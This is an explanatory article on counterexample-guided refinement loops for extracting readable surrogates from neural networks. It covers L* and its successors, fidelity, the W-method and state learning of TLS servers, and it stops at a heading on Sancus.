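# Counterexample-guided refinement of surrogate models extracted from neural networks

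## What is a counterexample-guided refinement loop?

A counterexample-guided refinement loop produces a readable description of how a trained neural network behaves. It builds a simple model that imitates the network, searches for an input on which the two give different outputs, uses that input to correct the simple model, and then searches again. This is useful because a network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. Anyone with access can run the network on an input and see the output, but reading the weights tells them very little about how it behaves in general.

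The *source network* is the network under study. The *surrogate* is the readable model extracted from it, and the *hypothesis* is the version of the surrogate proposed in the current round. A *counterexample* is an input on which the hypothesis and the source network disagree.

### Why people want a surrogate

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) lists five reasons for wanting readable models. The first is that users of a system, such as one for medical diagnosis, may want to check how it reaches its decisions before they rely on it. A readable model can also reveal unnoticed relationships in the data, explain individual decisions, suggest better input features, and show how training has changed a theory that experts wrote beforehand.

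Training a readable model directly on the data sometimes gives a less accurate model than extracting one from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik compared these approaches on 303 heart-disease records in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Their networks classified 84.5% of held-out cases correctly, while a decision tree trained on the same records with a standard algorithm was correct on 71.0%. Their program TREPAN built a tree by querying the networks. This tree was correct on 81.8% and gave the same output as the network on 94.1% of cases.

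Da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, whereas people can reason about a symbolic surrogate in its own right.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases fall in the 10% has no reason to trust it. If the agreement were perfect, the network would be redundant. Rudin also points out that a surrogate can match the network's outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a network predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate with a rule about race might imitate the network quite well, although the network never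 uses race.

Rudin prefers using interpretable models from the start. Where a network is already in use, her objection also describes a refinement loop's task, which is to find the 10% of cases where the surrogate disagrees with the network. A search can expose errors like the race rule. If changing only the race entry in a record flips the surrogate's output but not the network's, the altered record is a counterexample.

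### What fidelity measures

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which surrogate and source network give the same output. The share depends on which inputs count and how often, so a fidelity figure always belongs to a distribution. For a surrogate *h*, a network *N* and a distribution *D*:

fidelity = Pr[*h*(*x*) = *N*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

In practice researchers usually estimate it on a test set, as Craven and Shavlik did.

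Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, whereas accuracy compares outputs with the truth. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear surrogate to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. Because the outputs are numbers, he measured fit by explained variance instead of the share of matching labels. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. Fidelity can also vary greatly with the input distribution. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, a linear surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs for middle-income homes and 29% for the lowest-income tenth.

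A surrogate with 99% fidelity on test data can still disagree with the network on many inputs. A network with 40 yes/no features has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and 1% of those is 11 billion. Test fidelity is also weak evidence of fidelity on inputs unlike those in the test set, which may be the ones a reader of the surrogate cares about.

Two experiments show how easily ordinary testing misses rare errors. Both examine networks' errors on a known task, but rare disagreements between a surrogate and a network are just as hard to find by sampling.

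- Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings. While building a surrogate, their search turned up "25.net", which the network accepts as an email address, in under two seconds. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.
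- Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, trained 150 transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to recognise correct additions of ten-bit numbers. Ten models that had passed all training and validation checks still made errors on held-out sums, with a median of five errors each, and no two of them erred on the same input. A tester drawing held-out examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them for a 95% chance of catching all ten models. That is about 96% of the whole pool.

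### Three kinds of surrogate

A *decision tree* classifies an input through a series of tests. In Craven's made-up heart disease example, the first test uses the result of a resting electrocardiogram to choose one of three branches. A later test on one branch checks whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each path ends in a leaf marked "disease" or "okay".

A *rule set* is a collection of if-then statements. When their order matters, people call it a rule list. Rudin prints one for predicting arrest within two years: if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest; else if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest; else if there are more than three priors, predict arrest. Everyone else gets the opposite prediction. (An algorithm learned this list from data, with no network involved, but surrogates take the same form.)

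Trees and rules suit inputs with a fixed list of features. For strings of any length, the usual surrogate is a *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA. It has finitely many states, including one starting state, and exactly one transition for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading it ends in an accepting state. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives an example with two states over the symbols *a* and *b*. The automaton starts in q0, which is its only accepting state. Either symbol moves it from q0 to q1. In q1, *b* keeps it there and *a* returns it to q0. So it accepts *aa* and *aba*, and rejects *a* and *ab*.

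### The five steps

The loop has the same outline for all three kinds of surrogate.

1. **Fit.** Build a surrogate from some inputs, each labelled with the source network's output.
2. **Search for a disagreement.** Look for an input on which the hypothesis and the network might differ. The procedure that does this is the *counterexample oracle*. It may sample at random, run designed tests, or call a solver.
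3. **Ask the network for the right label.** Run the candidate input through the source network. "Right" means only what the network outputs. If the network accepts "25.net", a faithful surrogate has to accept it too.
4. **Update.** Change the surrogate so that it gives the network's output on the counterexample.
5. **Repeat or stop.** Go back to the search. Stop when it comes back empty or when the time or size budget runs out.

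Random sampling merges steps 2 and 3, since it runs the network on every candidate. Other oracles search an approximation of the network that takes less compute, so they need step 3 as a separate check against the network itself. Weiss and colleagues, for example, compare the hypothesis with a simplified model of the network's internal states. When the two differ on a string, running the actual network on it shows which one is wrong, so their method never returns a false counterexample.

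### Two kinds of query

The theory behind the loop is older than its use on neural networks. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the label of a string it chooses. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample.

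A neural network answers a membership query with one forward pass, a single run from input to output. It can't answer an equivalence query this way, because each run gives the label of only one string, while a hypothesis about strings of any length makes infinitely many predictions. Weiss and colleagues call the equivalence problem for recurrent networks "likely to be intractable" and approximate it. Every loop on a network of realistic size has to do something similar, and the counterexample oracle is the procedure it uses in place of an exact equivalence check.

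The simplest replacement is random sampling with a statistical guarantee, called a *PAC ("probably approximately correct") equivalence test*. Da Silva and Yovine use one to build surrogates of transformers. Suppose the user wants at most a 5% chance, over the whole run, of accepting a hypothesis that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. Their formula then requires 369 random inputs for the first equivalence query and 993 for the tenth. The test takes little compute, but its guarantee only concerns how often disagreements occur under that distribution and doesn't rule them out.

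In their computer-checked proof about L\*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig separate two properties of a teacher. The algorithm is certain to finish if some DFA can describe the target and every counterexample is genuine. For the result to be correct, the teacher must also confirm only correct hypotheses. When the teacher is a network, one forward pass is enough to check that a counterexample is genuine, but an approximate equivalence check can't guarantee that a confirmed hypothesis is correct.

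### Two rounds on a toy classifier

In this example, the source network takes a number between 0 and 10 and outputs "yes" or "no". It outputs "yes" from 2.6 to 7.2 and, because of a quirk of training, from 9.40 to 9.41. The person building the surrogate does not know these ranges and can only run the network.

The surrogate assigns a label to each interval of numbers. The fitting procedure sorts the labelled numbers, puts a boundary halfway between neighbours with different labels, and extends the outermost labels to the ends of the range. It starts with four inputs, with 1 and 2 labelled "no" and 5 and 6 labelled "yes", so the only boundary is at 3.5.

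| Stage | Surrogate outputs "yes" when | Fidelity, all numbers equally likely | Counterexample found | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | *x* > 3.5 | 63.1% | 9 | no |
| Round 2 | 3.5 < *x* < 7.5 | 87.9% | 3 | yes |
| After round 2 | 2.5 < *x* < 7.5 | 95.9% | | |

In round 1 the search tries 9. The hypothesis gives "yes" and the network gives "no", so the refit places a second boundary halfway between 6 and 9. In round 2 the search finds 3, and the first boundary moves to 2.5. The first correction also introduces a small error. The original hypothesis was correct in the narrow region near 9.4 only because it gave "yes" to everything above 3.5, and after the refit it gives "no" there.

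### How the loop differs from its relatives

In a counterexample-guided refinement loop, the current surrogate's mistakes determine what data comes next. Craven and Shavlik similarly describe the general advantage of queries as gathering information where the learner needs it. In ordinary distillation, by contrast, an engineer labels a fixed set of inputs with the source network's outputs and trains a simpler model on them once. Eshbaugh's linear surrogates are trained this way. On the toy problem, distillation from the four starting inputs would end with the first hypothesis, which agrees with the network on all four but on only 63.1% of the range.

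The loop has little advantage over a fixed set of inputs on small problems. In the example above, the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 would have produced the same surrogate as the two rounds. The advantage grows when inputs have dozens of features or arbitrary length and a grid cannot cover them.

Two methods with similar names have different goals. Counterexample-guided program synthesis, which *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) describes, searches for a program that satisfies a logical specification. A solver checks each candidate against that specification, so there is no network whose behaviour the program must reproduce. Abstraction refinement for verification, which *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses, tries to prove one property of a network by proving it for a smaller network that overestimates the original's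 output. A counterexample is then an input on which the smaller network violates the property, even though the original network may satisfy it.

### Does the loop converge or only patch?

More rounds on the toy classifier work well near the surrogate's boundaries at 2.6 and 7.2. Each boundary lies halfway between a known "no" and a known "yes", so any counterexample found between those two points cuts the gap by more than half. Ten more counterexamples near 2.6 would locate the lower boundary to within a thousandth, and each one would correct the surrogate on many untested inputs.

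Even with both edges exact, the surrogate still misses the sliver. Its fidelity is 99.9%, and a test with 369 random inputs would fail to detect the sliver about seven times in ten. If the search hits the sliver, say at 9.405, the refit surrogate outputs "yes" for everything above about 9.2, and fidelity falls to 92.1% until further counterexamples narrow that region to the sliver. Finding this sliver would not help the search find a second one elsewhere.

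A real source network may have a few smooth edges, many slivers, or a mixture, and whoever runs the loop does not know which in advance. Does the loop converge on the network's behaviour, or does it only repair disagreements one at a time as it finds them?

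## How does L* turn a counterexample into a better automaton?

If a DFA with *n* states describes the target exactly and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, L\* is guaranteed to find that DFA after at most *n* equivalence queries. This works because L\* uses each counterexample to correct the hypothesis's states instead of storing it as an exception. It finds two strings that the hypothesis wrongly sends to the same state and gives them separate states.

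L\* needs both membership and equivalence queries. Membership queries alone can't identify the target language because, as a lecture at the University of Warsaw points out, infinitely many regular languages (sets of strings that some DFA accepts exactly) fit any finite set of answers. A learner could in principle use only equivalence queries, proposing every possible DFA in turn, but this would be far too slow.

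### The observation table

Two strings can share a state only if every continuation gives both the same label. If the target accepts *aa* and rejects *ba*, then *a* and *b* need separate states, because appending *a* to each gives different labels.

L\* records such comparisons in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. The entry is 1 if the target accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. The upper part holds the prefixes that stand for states, and the lower part holds their one-symbol extensions, which determine the transitions. At the start, the only upper prefix and the only suffix are the empty string, ε.

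The learner can read an automaton off the table once it has two properties:

- The table is *closed* if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that does not exist yet. L\* repairs this by moving the prefix with the new row to the upper part.
- The table is *consistent* if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol extends both. Otherwise one state would need two different transitions on that symbol. L\* repairs this by adding a column. The new suffix is the symbol followed by the old suffix on which the extended rows differ.

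Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state. The automaton starts in the row of ε, and a state accepts if its entry in the ε column is 1. A symbol *c* leads from the row of a prefix *s* to the row of *sc*.

### A run by hand

The target in this run is the set of strings over {a, b} with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s, the example Angluin used in 1987. The set contains ε, *aa* and *abab*, but not *a* or *abb*.

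At the start, ε has the entry 1, and the lower prefixes *a* and *b* have 0. No upper row equals 0, so the table is not closed. L\* moves *a* to the upper part and queries *aa* and *ab*.

| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 |
| upper | a | 0 |
| lower | b | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 |
| lower | ab | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent, and its two distinct rows give a hypothesis with two states. This hypothesis is the example DFA from the previous section.

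The teacher returns the counterexample *bb*, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L\* adds *bb* and its prefix *b* to the upper part, and their extensions to the lower part. Now *a* and *b* have the same row, but *aa* has the entry 1 and *ba* has 0. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds the column *a*.

| Part | Prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 |
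| upper | b | 0 | 0 |
| upper | bb | 1 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 | 0 |
| lower | ab | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bba | 0 | 1 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 0 |

The upper part now has three distinct rows, which give three states.

| State | Accepts? | On *a* | On *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | yes | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | no | 10 | 00 |
| 00 | no | 00 | 10 |

This hypothesis accepts *abb*, moving from state 10 to 01, then to 00 and back to 10. The target rejects *abb* because it contains a single *a*, so *abb* is the next counterexample. L\* adds *ab* and *abb* to the upper part of the table. The prefixes *b* and *ab* both have the row 00, so the hypothesis had merged them into one state. But appending *b* to each gives different rows, 10 for *bb* and 01 for *abb*, so L\* adds *b* as the third column.

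| Part | Prefix | ε | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| upper | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| upper | bb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | abb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | aba | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | abba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | abbb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

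Kyoto University's *Learning with queries* ends with the same table. The table's four distinct rows correspond to the four combinations of odd and even counts of *a*'s and *b*'s. The row 100 means that both counts are even, 010 that only the count of *a*'s is odd, 001 that only the count of *b*'s is odd, and 000 that both are odd. Each *a* switches the parity of the *a*'s and each *b* switches the parity of the *b*'s, so the automaton is correct and the teacher confirms it. The run took three equivalence queries, plus membership queries on 27 different strings.

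The counterexample *bb* corrected many strings at once. The two-state hypothesis rejects every string made only of *b*'s, while the three-state one classifies them all correctly. But the three-state hypothesis also makes new errors, such as misclassifying *abb*, which the two-state one got right. Among the 15 strings of up to three symbols, the number of errors falls from four to two and then to zero. Among strings of odd length, all of which the target rejects, the three-state hypothesis is wrong exactly as often as the two-state one. Fidelity measured on such strings would show no improvement from the first counterexample, although L\* had found a state that the target really has.

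### Why every counterexample adds a state

Two strings are equivalent if appending the same suffix to both always produces strings with the same label. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest DFA for a regular language has one state per class, which limits how many states L* has to find.

If two prefixes have different rows, some column separates them, so they belong to different classes. The table therefore cannot have more distinct rows than the target has classes.

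Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove by contradiction that each counterexample produces a new row. Let *w* be a counterexample, and suppose the table stays consistent after L\* adds all prefixes of *w*.

1. Before reading anything, the old hypothesis is in the row of ε.
2. Suppose that after some prefix *p* of *w* it is in the row of *p*. An older prefix *s* in the upper part has the same row.
3. Let *c* be the next symbol. Because the table is consistent, *pc* and *sc* have equal rows. The hypothesis moves to the row of *sc*, so it is now in the row of *pc*.
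4. Repeating this to the end of *w* puts the hypothesis in the row of *w*. The ε entry of that row is the target's label for *w*, so hypothesis and target agree on *w*.

The automaton and the network disagree on the counterexample *w*, so the table must have become inconsistent. The column added to repair it splits at least one old state in two.

In the run above, step 3 fails at the second symbol of *bb*. The hypothesis put *a* and *b* in the same state, so it gave *bb* the same label as *ab*, but the target accepts *bb* and rejects *ab*.

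Every failed equivalence query thus adds at least one state. The first hypothesis has at least one state and no hypothesis has more than *n*, so at most *n* − 1 queries can fail. Including the final query, which succeeds, L* makes at most *n* equivalence queries. The example needed three instead of the maximum of four because its first hypothesis already had two states.

The argument requires the teacher to return an actual string. Wissmann (2026) proved in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* that no learner can succeed with polynomially many queries if the teacher answers a wrong hypothesis with only "no". His proof uses targets that accept a single secret string. If the string has 20 symbols over {a, b}, there are 1,048,576 candidates, and in the worst case each query rules out only one of them, even though a DFA with 22 states describes the target. If the teacher returns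 counterexamples, the learner can find the secret string by proposing an automaton that rejects everything, because that string is the only possible counterexample. A fidelity score has the same weakness as a bare "no", because a score of 99% shows that the surrogate is wrong on some inputs without identifying any of them.

### Long counterexamples

Angluin's version of L\* adds a row for every prefix of a counterexample. With *k* symbols in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most *m* symbols, the upper part holds at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) prefixes. The lower part is at most *k* times as large, and there are at most *n* columns. The number of membership queries is therefore at most

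(*k* + 1) · *n* · (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)).

For the run above this gives 156, well over the 27 strings that L\* queried. The factor *m* becomes a problem when a search returns long strings.

Adding the counterexample without its prefixes breaks the algorithm, though it would take fewer queries. Mascherbauer and Aichernig give an example in which the target accepts only *ab*. A table with the upper prefixes ε and *ab* and the single column ε is closed and consistent, and it records that the target accepts *ab*. But the automaton built from this table rejects *ab*, because no transition leads to the accepting state.

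*Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) describes two alternatives. Maler and Pnueli add all suffixes of the counterexample as columns and leave the rows unchanged. Rivest and Schapire add only one suffix, which they find by binary search.

Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) explain this search in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*. In their version of L\*, all upper prefixes have different rows, so each state has exactly one representative. The learner replaces the first *i* symbols of the counterexample with the representative of the state that the hypothesis reaches after them, then asks the target for the label of the result. When *i* = 0, the result is the counterexample itself, which the target and the hypothesis label differently. When all symbols are replaced, only a representative is left, and the target gives it the same label that the hypothesis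 gave the counterexample. The target's label must therefore change between some *i* and *i* + 1.

Here is the search for *abb* and the three-state hypothesis, whose states have the representatives ε, *a* and *b*.

| Symbols replaced | Representative | Remaining symbols | String queried | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | abb | abb | 0 |
| 1 | a | bb | abb | 0 |
| 2 | b | b | bb | 1 |
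| 3 | ε | none | ε | 1 |

The label changes when *b* replaces *ab*. Both strings lead to the same state in the hypothesis, but appending the remaining suffix *b* gives them different labels. The learner adds *b* as a column. The row for *ab* then differs from every upper prefix's row, so closing the table makes *ab* a fourth state. Binary search finds such a change in about log₂ *m* queries, without testing every position. With this search, the learner needs at most (*k* + 1)*n*² + *n* log₂ *m* membership queries, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017).

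### Later learners

L\* fills in every cell of its table, although a few entries in a row are often enough to identify a state. Kearns and Vazirani replace the table with a classification tree. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a representative string for one state. To find the state of a string, the learner appends the root's suffix to it, asks for the label of the result, follows the matching branch, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

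For the even–even language, the tree can test ε first, then *a*, then *b*. To place the string *bab*, the learner queries *bab*, which the target rejects, and then *baba*, which it accepts. That leads to the leaf *a*, so the learner doesn't need to query *babb*.

The termination argument also applies here, since *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) explains that any two leaves belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, so there can't be more leaves than classes. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) reports that on verification problems this learner usually needs far fewer membership queries than Rivest and Schapire's, but a few more equivalence queries. That could be a disadvantage for a neural network, where a membership query takes one forward pass but an equivalence query requires a whole search.

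TTT, by Isberner, Howar and Steffen, also uses a tree. Long counterexamples tend to leave long suffixes in the tree, which make every later query longer, so TTT replaces them with shorter ones.

Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021) introduced L# in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*. L# keeps all observations in one tree with a node for every prefix seen so far. Two nodes are *apart* if the same suffix produced different outputs after each of them, which proves that they are different states. The learner maintains a *basis* of nodes that are all apart from one another, and looks at the nodes one symbol beyond it:

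- If one of these nodes is apart from the whole basis, it is a new state and joins the basis.
- If a node one symbol beyond the basis is missing, the learner queries it.
- If a node could still match two basis states, the learner queries it with a suffix that separates those two, which rules out at least one of them. For example, *a* and *b* differ on the suffix *a*. To place *ba*, the learner asks about *baa*. The target rejects it but accepts *aa*, so *ba* is not the same state as *a*.
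- If every node matches exactly one basis state, the learner builds a hypothesis and asks an equivalence query.

L# processes counterexamples with a binary search like Rivest and Schapire's. Wissmann proved, with a computer-checked proof, that L# needs at most (*k* + 1)*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1 queries, counting both kinds. His bound is for Mealy machines, which are automata that produce an output on every transition.

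The table shows the worst-case limits for four states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols.

| Learner | Limit on membership queries | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L\* with Angluin's prefixes | (*k* + 1)*n*(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) | 36,048 |
| Kearns–Vazirani | *n*²(*kn* + *m*) | 16,128 |
| L# (both kinds of query) | (*k* + 1)*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1 | 111 |
| L\* with Rivest and Schapire's search | (*k* + 1)*n*² + *n* log₂ *m* | 88 |

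These limits can be far from what happens in practice, and *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* calls the one for Kearns–Vazirani very loose. Vaandrager and colleagues compared learners on models of bank cards and network protocols with up to 66 states. Rivest and Schapire's version of L\* sent the most symbols while building hypotheses. L# was among the learners that sent the fewest on every model when it could choose each test symbol based on the previous output. All the learners had similar totals when the count also included the tests used in place of equivalence queries, because those tests accounted for most of the symbols.

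Fica and Otop (2025) argue in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* that better learners can reduce the number of queries only up to a point, since identifying one DFA among exponentially many takes a minimum amount of information. They save queries by telling the learner some facts about the target in advance. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) instead relaxes the task by letting the teacher answer "don't care" for some strings. The learner then looks for the smallest DFA that classifies the others correctly. This might suit networks whose behaviour on malformed inputs is of no interest.

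### The verified implementation

Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L\* in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved their theorems about the code that runs. The L\* part has about 2,400 lines, of which roughly three quarters are proofs. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote some of the later proofs, including those of the final correctness theorems, and Lean checked all of them.

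As the previous section explained, L\* needs a regular target and genuine counterexamples to terminate, and its result is correct only if the teacher also never confirms a wrong hypothesis. L\* never proposes a hypothesis with more states than the smallest correct DFA, which has *n* states, so the teacher only has to reject wrong hypotheses up to that size. Even if the teacher wrongly confirms one, the result has at most *n* states.

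Together, these theorems show that if the teacher misses a counterexample and wrongly confirms a hypothesis, the resulting automaton has no spurious states. It does have fewer states than the target, so it merges strings that the target treats differently.

In another run on the even–even language, the teacher answered each equivalence query by testing 500 random strings of ten symbols and their prefixes. It returned the counterexamples *bb* and then *bab* in place of the *abb* in the run above, and L\* again ended with four states. Random testing can miss errors, so the correctness theorem does not cover this run. The result could still be proved correct afterwards, because the target's four-state DFA was already known. Someone extracting a surrogate from a neural network has no known state count to compare with.

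### Two premises that a network may break

L* stops by itself only if the target is regular. A network trained on strings may compute something that no DFA can match on inputs of every length. The number of states then has no upper limit, and as Wissmann notes, the teacher can always find another, longer counterexample. Each counterexample still adds a state that reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, because two prefixes with different rows need separate states whether or not the target is regular.

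L\* also needs correct answers to its equivalence queries. Fica and Otop point out that equivalence with an automaton is undecidable even for ordinary programs. If an approximate search misses a disagreement, L\* stops with an automaton that has too few states, and the error can't be detected from its table.

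## What did learning models of black-box software teach before networks?

For more than two decades, software engineers have used automata learning on systems whose code they cannot see or easily read, such as bank cards, web servers and industrial controllers. They have no exact equivalence query either, so they use tests instead. They know exactly what passing those tests proves, and they have found serious faults in these systems using models that were still far from complete.

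The learner sends a sequence of inputs to the system, records the outputs, resets the system and sends the next sequence. A small program called a test harness translates each symbol of the alphabet into a real message or action. Since software usually gives more informative outputs than "accept" or "reject", the learned model is often a Mealy machine.

### Black-box checking

In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) asked how to test whether a hidden system obeys a given rule, such as never reaching a state where it stops taking inputs. For a known automaton, a *model checker* can answer this by searching for an input sequence that breaks the rule. Peled and colleagues ran a model checker on every hypothesis L\* produces.

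1. L\* builds a hypothesis from experiments on the system.
2. The model checker searches the hypothesis for a sequence that breaks the rule.
3. If there is one, the tester runs it on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, the tester has found a genuine fault. If it does not, the sequence is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to refine the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, the tester compares it with the system by *conformance testing*, which means running test inputs derived from the hypothesis. Any mismatch goes back to L\*. If there is none, the tester concludes that the system obeys the rule.

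The method assumes that the system is deterministic and that the tester knows its input alphabet, can reset it, and has an upper limit on its number of states. Without that limit, the tester can still run the loop for as long as time allows, and any fault the tester finds is real. But finding no fault doesn't rule one out, because the system may have more states than the tests covered.

### The W-method

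For step 4, Peled and colleagues use a test that Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow in 1978, now usually called the W-method. It needs one *access string* leading to each state of the hypothesis, and a set *W* of suffixes that tells any two of those states apart. The observation table of L\* supplies both. The tester also picks a number *k*, the number of states the system may have beyond those in the hypothesis. (In the query limits above, *k* was the alphabet size.) The test suite then consists of all strings of this form:

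access string + any middle part of up to *k* + 1 symbols + suffix from *W*

The three-state hypothesis from the even–even example wrongly accepts *abb*. Its access strings are ε, *a* and *b*, and *W* contains ε and *a*. For *k* = 0 the suite has eleven strings: ε, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb*, *aaa*, *aba*, *baa* and *bba*. The hypothesis classifies all of them correctly, but the target has four states, one more than the hypothesis, so passing with *k* = 0 does not prove the hypothesis correct. For *k* = 1 the suite has 23 strings, including *abb*, which the hypothesis misclassifies.

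If a hypothesis passes every test and the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis, the two must be equivalent.

1. The system's outputs on the suffixes in *W* differ from one access string to the next, so the access strings lead to different states of the system. They reach at least as many states as the hypothesis has.
2. At most *k* states are left. Allowing one more symbol always reaches at least one new state until none remain, so an access string followed by at most *k* symbols can reach every state of the system.
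3. If two of these strings reach the same state of the system, they produce the same outputs on *W*. They must then lead to the same state of the hypothesis, because *W* separates all of its states. So each state of the system matches exactly one state of the hypothesis.
4. The suite also tests each of these strings with one more symbol added, so the match still holds after every transition. Matching states have the same label, and the two automata therefore agree on all strings.

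The limit on the number of states matters only in step 2. The same tests would work for a far larger system if each of its states were within *k* symbols of an access string. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to Vaandrager and Melse. The tests miss behaviour that starts only after a longer sequence.

The number of tests grows quickly. The table gives the suite size for a three-state hypothesis with different alphabets but the same access strings and *W*.

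| Extra states *k* | 2 symbols | 10 symbols | 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 59 | 1,199 |
| 1 | 23 | 591 | 239,801 |
| 2 | 47 | 5,911 | 47,960,201 |
| 3 | 95 | 59,111 | 9,592,040,201 |

Each extra state that the system may have beyond those in the hypothesis multiplies the testing work by roughly the size of the alphabet. For a hypothesis with *l* states, a system with at most *n* = *l* + *k* states and an alphabet of *p* symbols, the work is on the order of *l*² · *n* · *p*^(*k*+1). Some of the systems that Pellen and colleagues studied have about 200 inputs, and they report that such tests are feasible on these systems only up to *k* = 2.

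A better test suite cannot avoid this growth in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with a *combination lock*, an automaton that reaches its last state only after the right code and returns to the start after a wrong symbol. With ten keys and a six-key code, any method that is certain to find the last state needs at least a million key presses. They call such automata pathological and show that tests can find a fault in polynomial time in almost all randomly generated machines. Even for these machines, proving that there is no fault takes a number of tests exponential in *k*.

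### Faults in TLS servers

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Client and server exchange a fixed sequence of messages, called the handshake, to agree on encryption keys before sending data. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine TLS implementations, using the W-method with *k* = 2. The server models, learned with an alphabet of eight messages, had 6 to 16 states and took between six minutes and a little over eight hours to learn.

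De Ruiter and Poll then read the models, looking for unexpected routes to data exchange and for states that the protocol doesn't need. They found new security flaws in three implementations.

- The model of Java's TLS library had a second route to the exchange of data, which skipped the client's message that switches on encryption. A server on this route accepted unencrypted data.
- GnuTLS had 12 states, several of them forming a "shadow" copy of the handshake. A keep-alive message, called a heartbeat, led into it. This message erased the record that the server uses to check that nobody has altered the handshake. A later version, with the bug fixed, had 7 states.
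- In OpenSSL, one additional message after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions.

L\* creates no spurious states, so the extra states in these models represented real behaviour. Across four successive versions of OpenSSL, the models shrank from 16 states to 11, 10 and 7. A surrogate that keeps growing may therefore accurately describe a messy system.

Most of the effort went into testing learned models for counterexamples. For the RSA BSAFE for C library, the learner needed 584 membership queries, while the search for counterexamples took 26,353. Knowledge about the system greatly reduced this testing. A server's output never changes after it closes the connection, so extending a test past that point reveals nothing new. Leaving out these longer tests cut the number of tests for a GnuTLS server from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes,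 and the resulting model still had nine states.

OpenSSL also violated the assumption that the software has finitely many states. It stored heartbeat requests that arrived during the handshake and answered them afterwards, so a model would need a separate state for every possible number of stored requests. De Ruiter and Poll had to remove heartbeats from the alphabet. They note that their method would miss a deliberate backdoor that opens when someone sends a particular message 100 times. Eight message types allow about 2 × 10^90 sequences of 100 messages.

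Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried the same approach on live servers. Starting from 7,337 domains, they obtained 1,304 models. Because of network delays and load balancing, a server could give different answers to the same query. When this happened, they repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer. They relied largely on random tests instead of the W-method, running 42,000 for each state of a hypothesis. They found 11 domains on which an attacker could bypass the check that protects the handshake from tampering.

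### Sancus: a proof and its implementation

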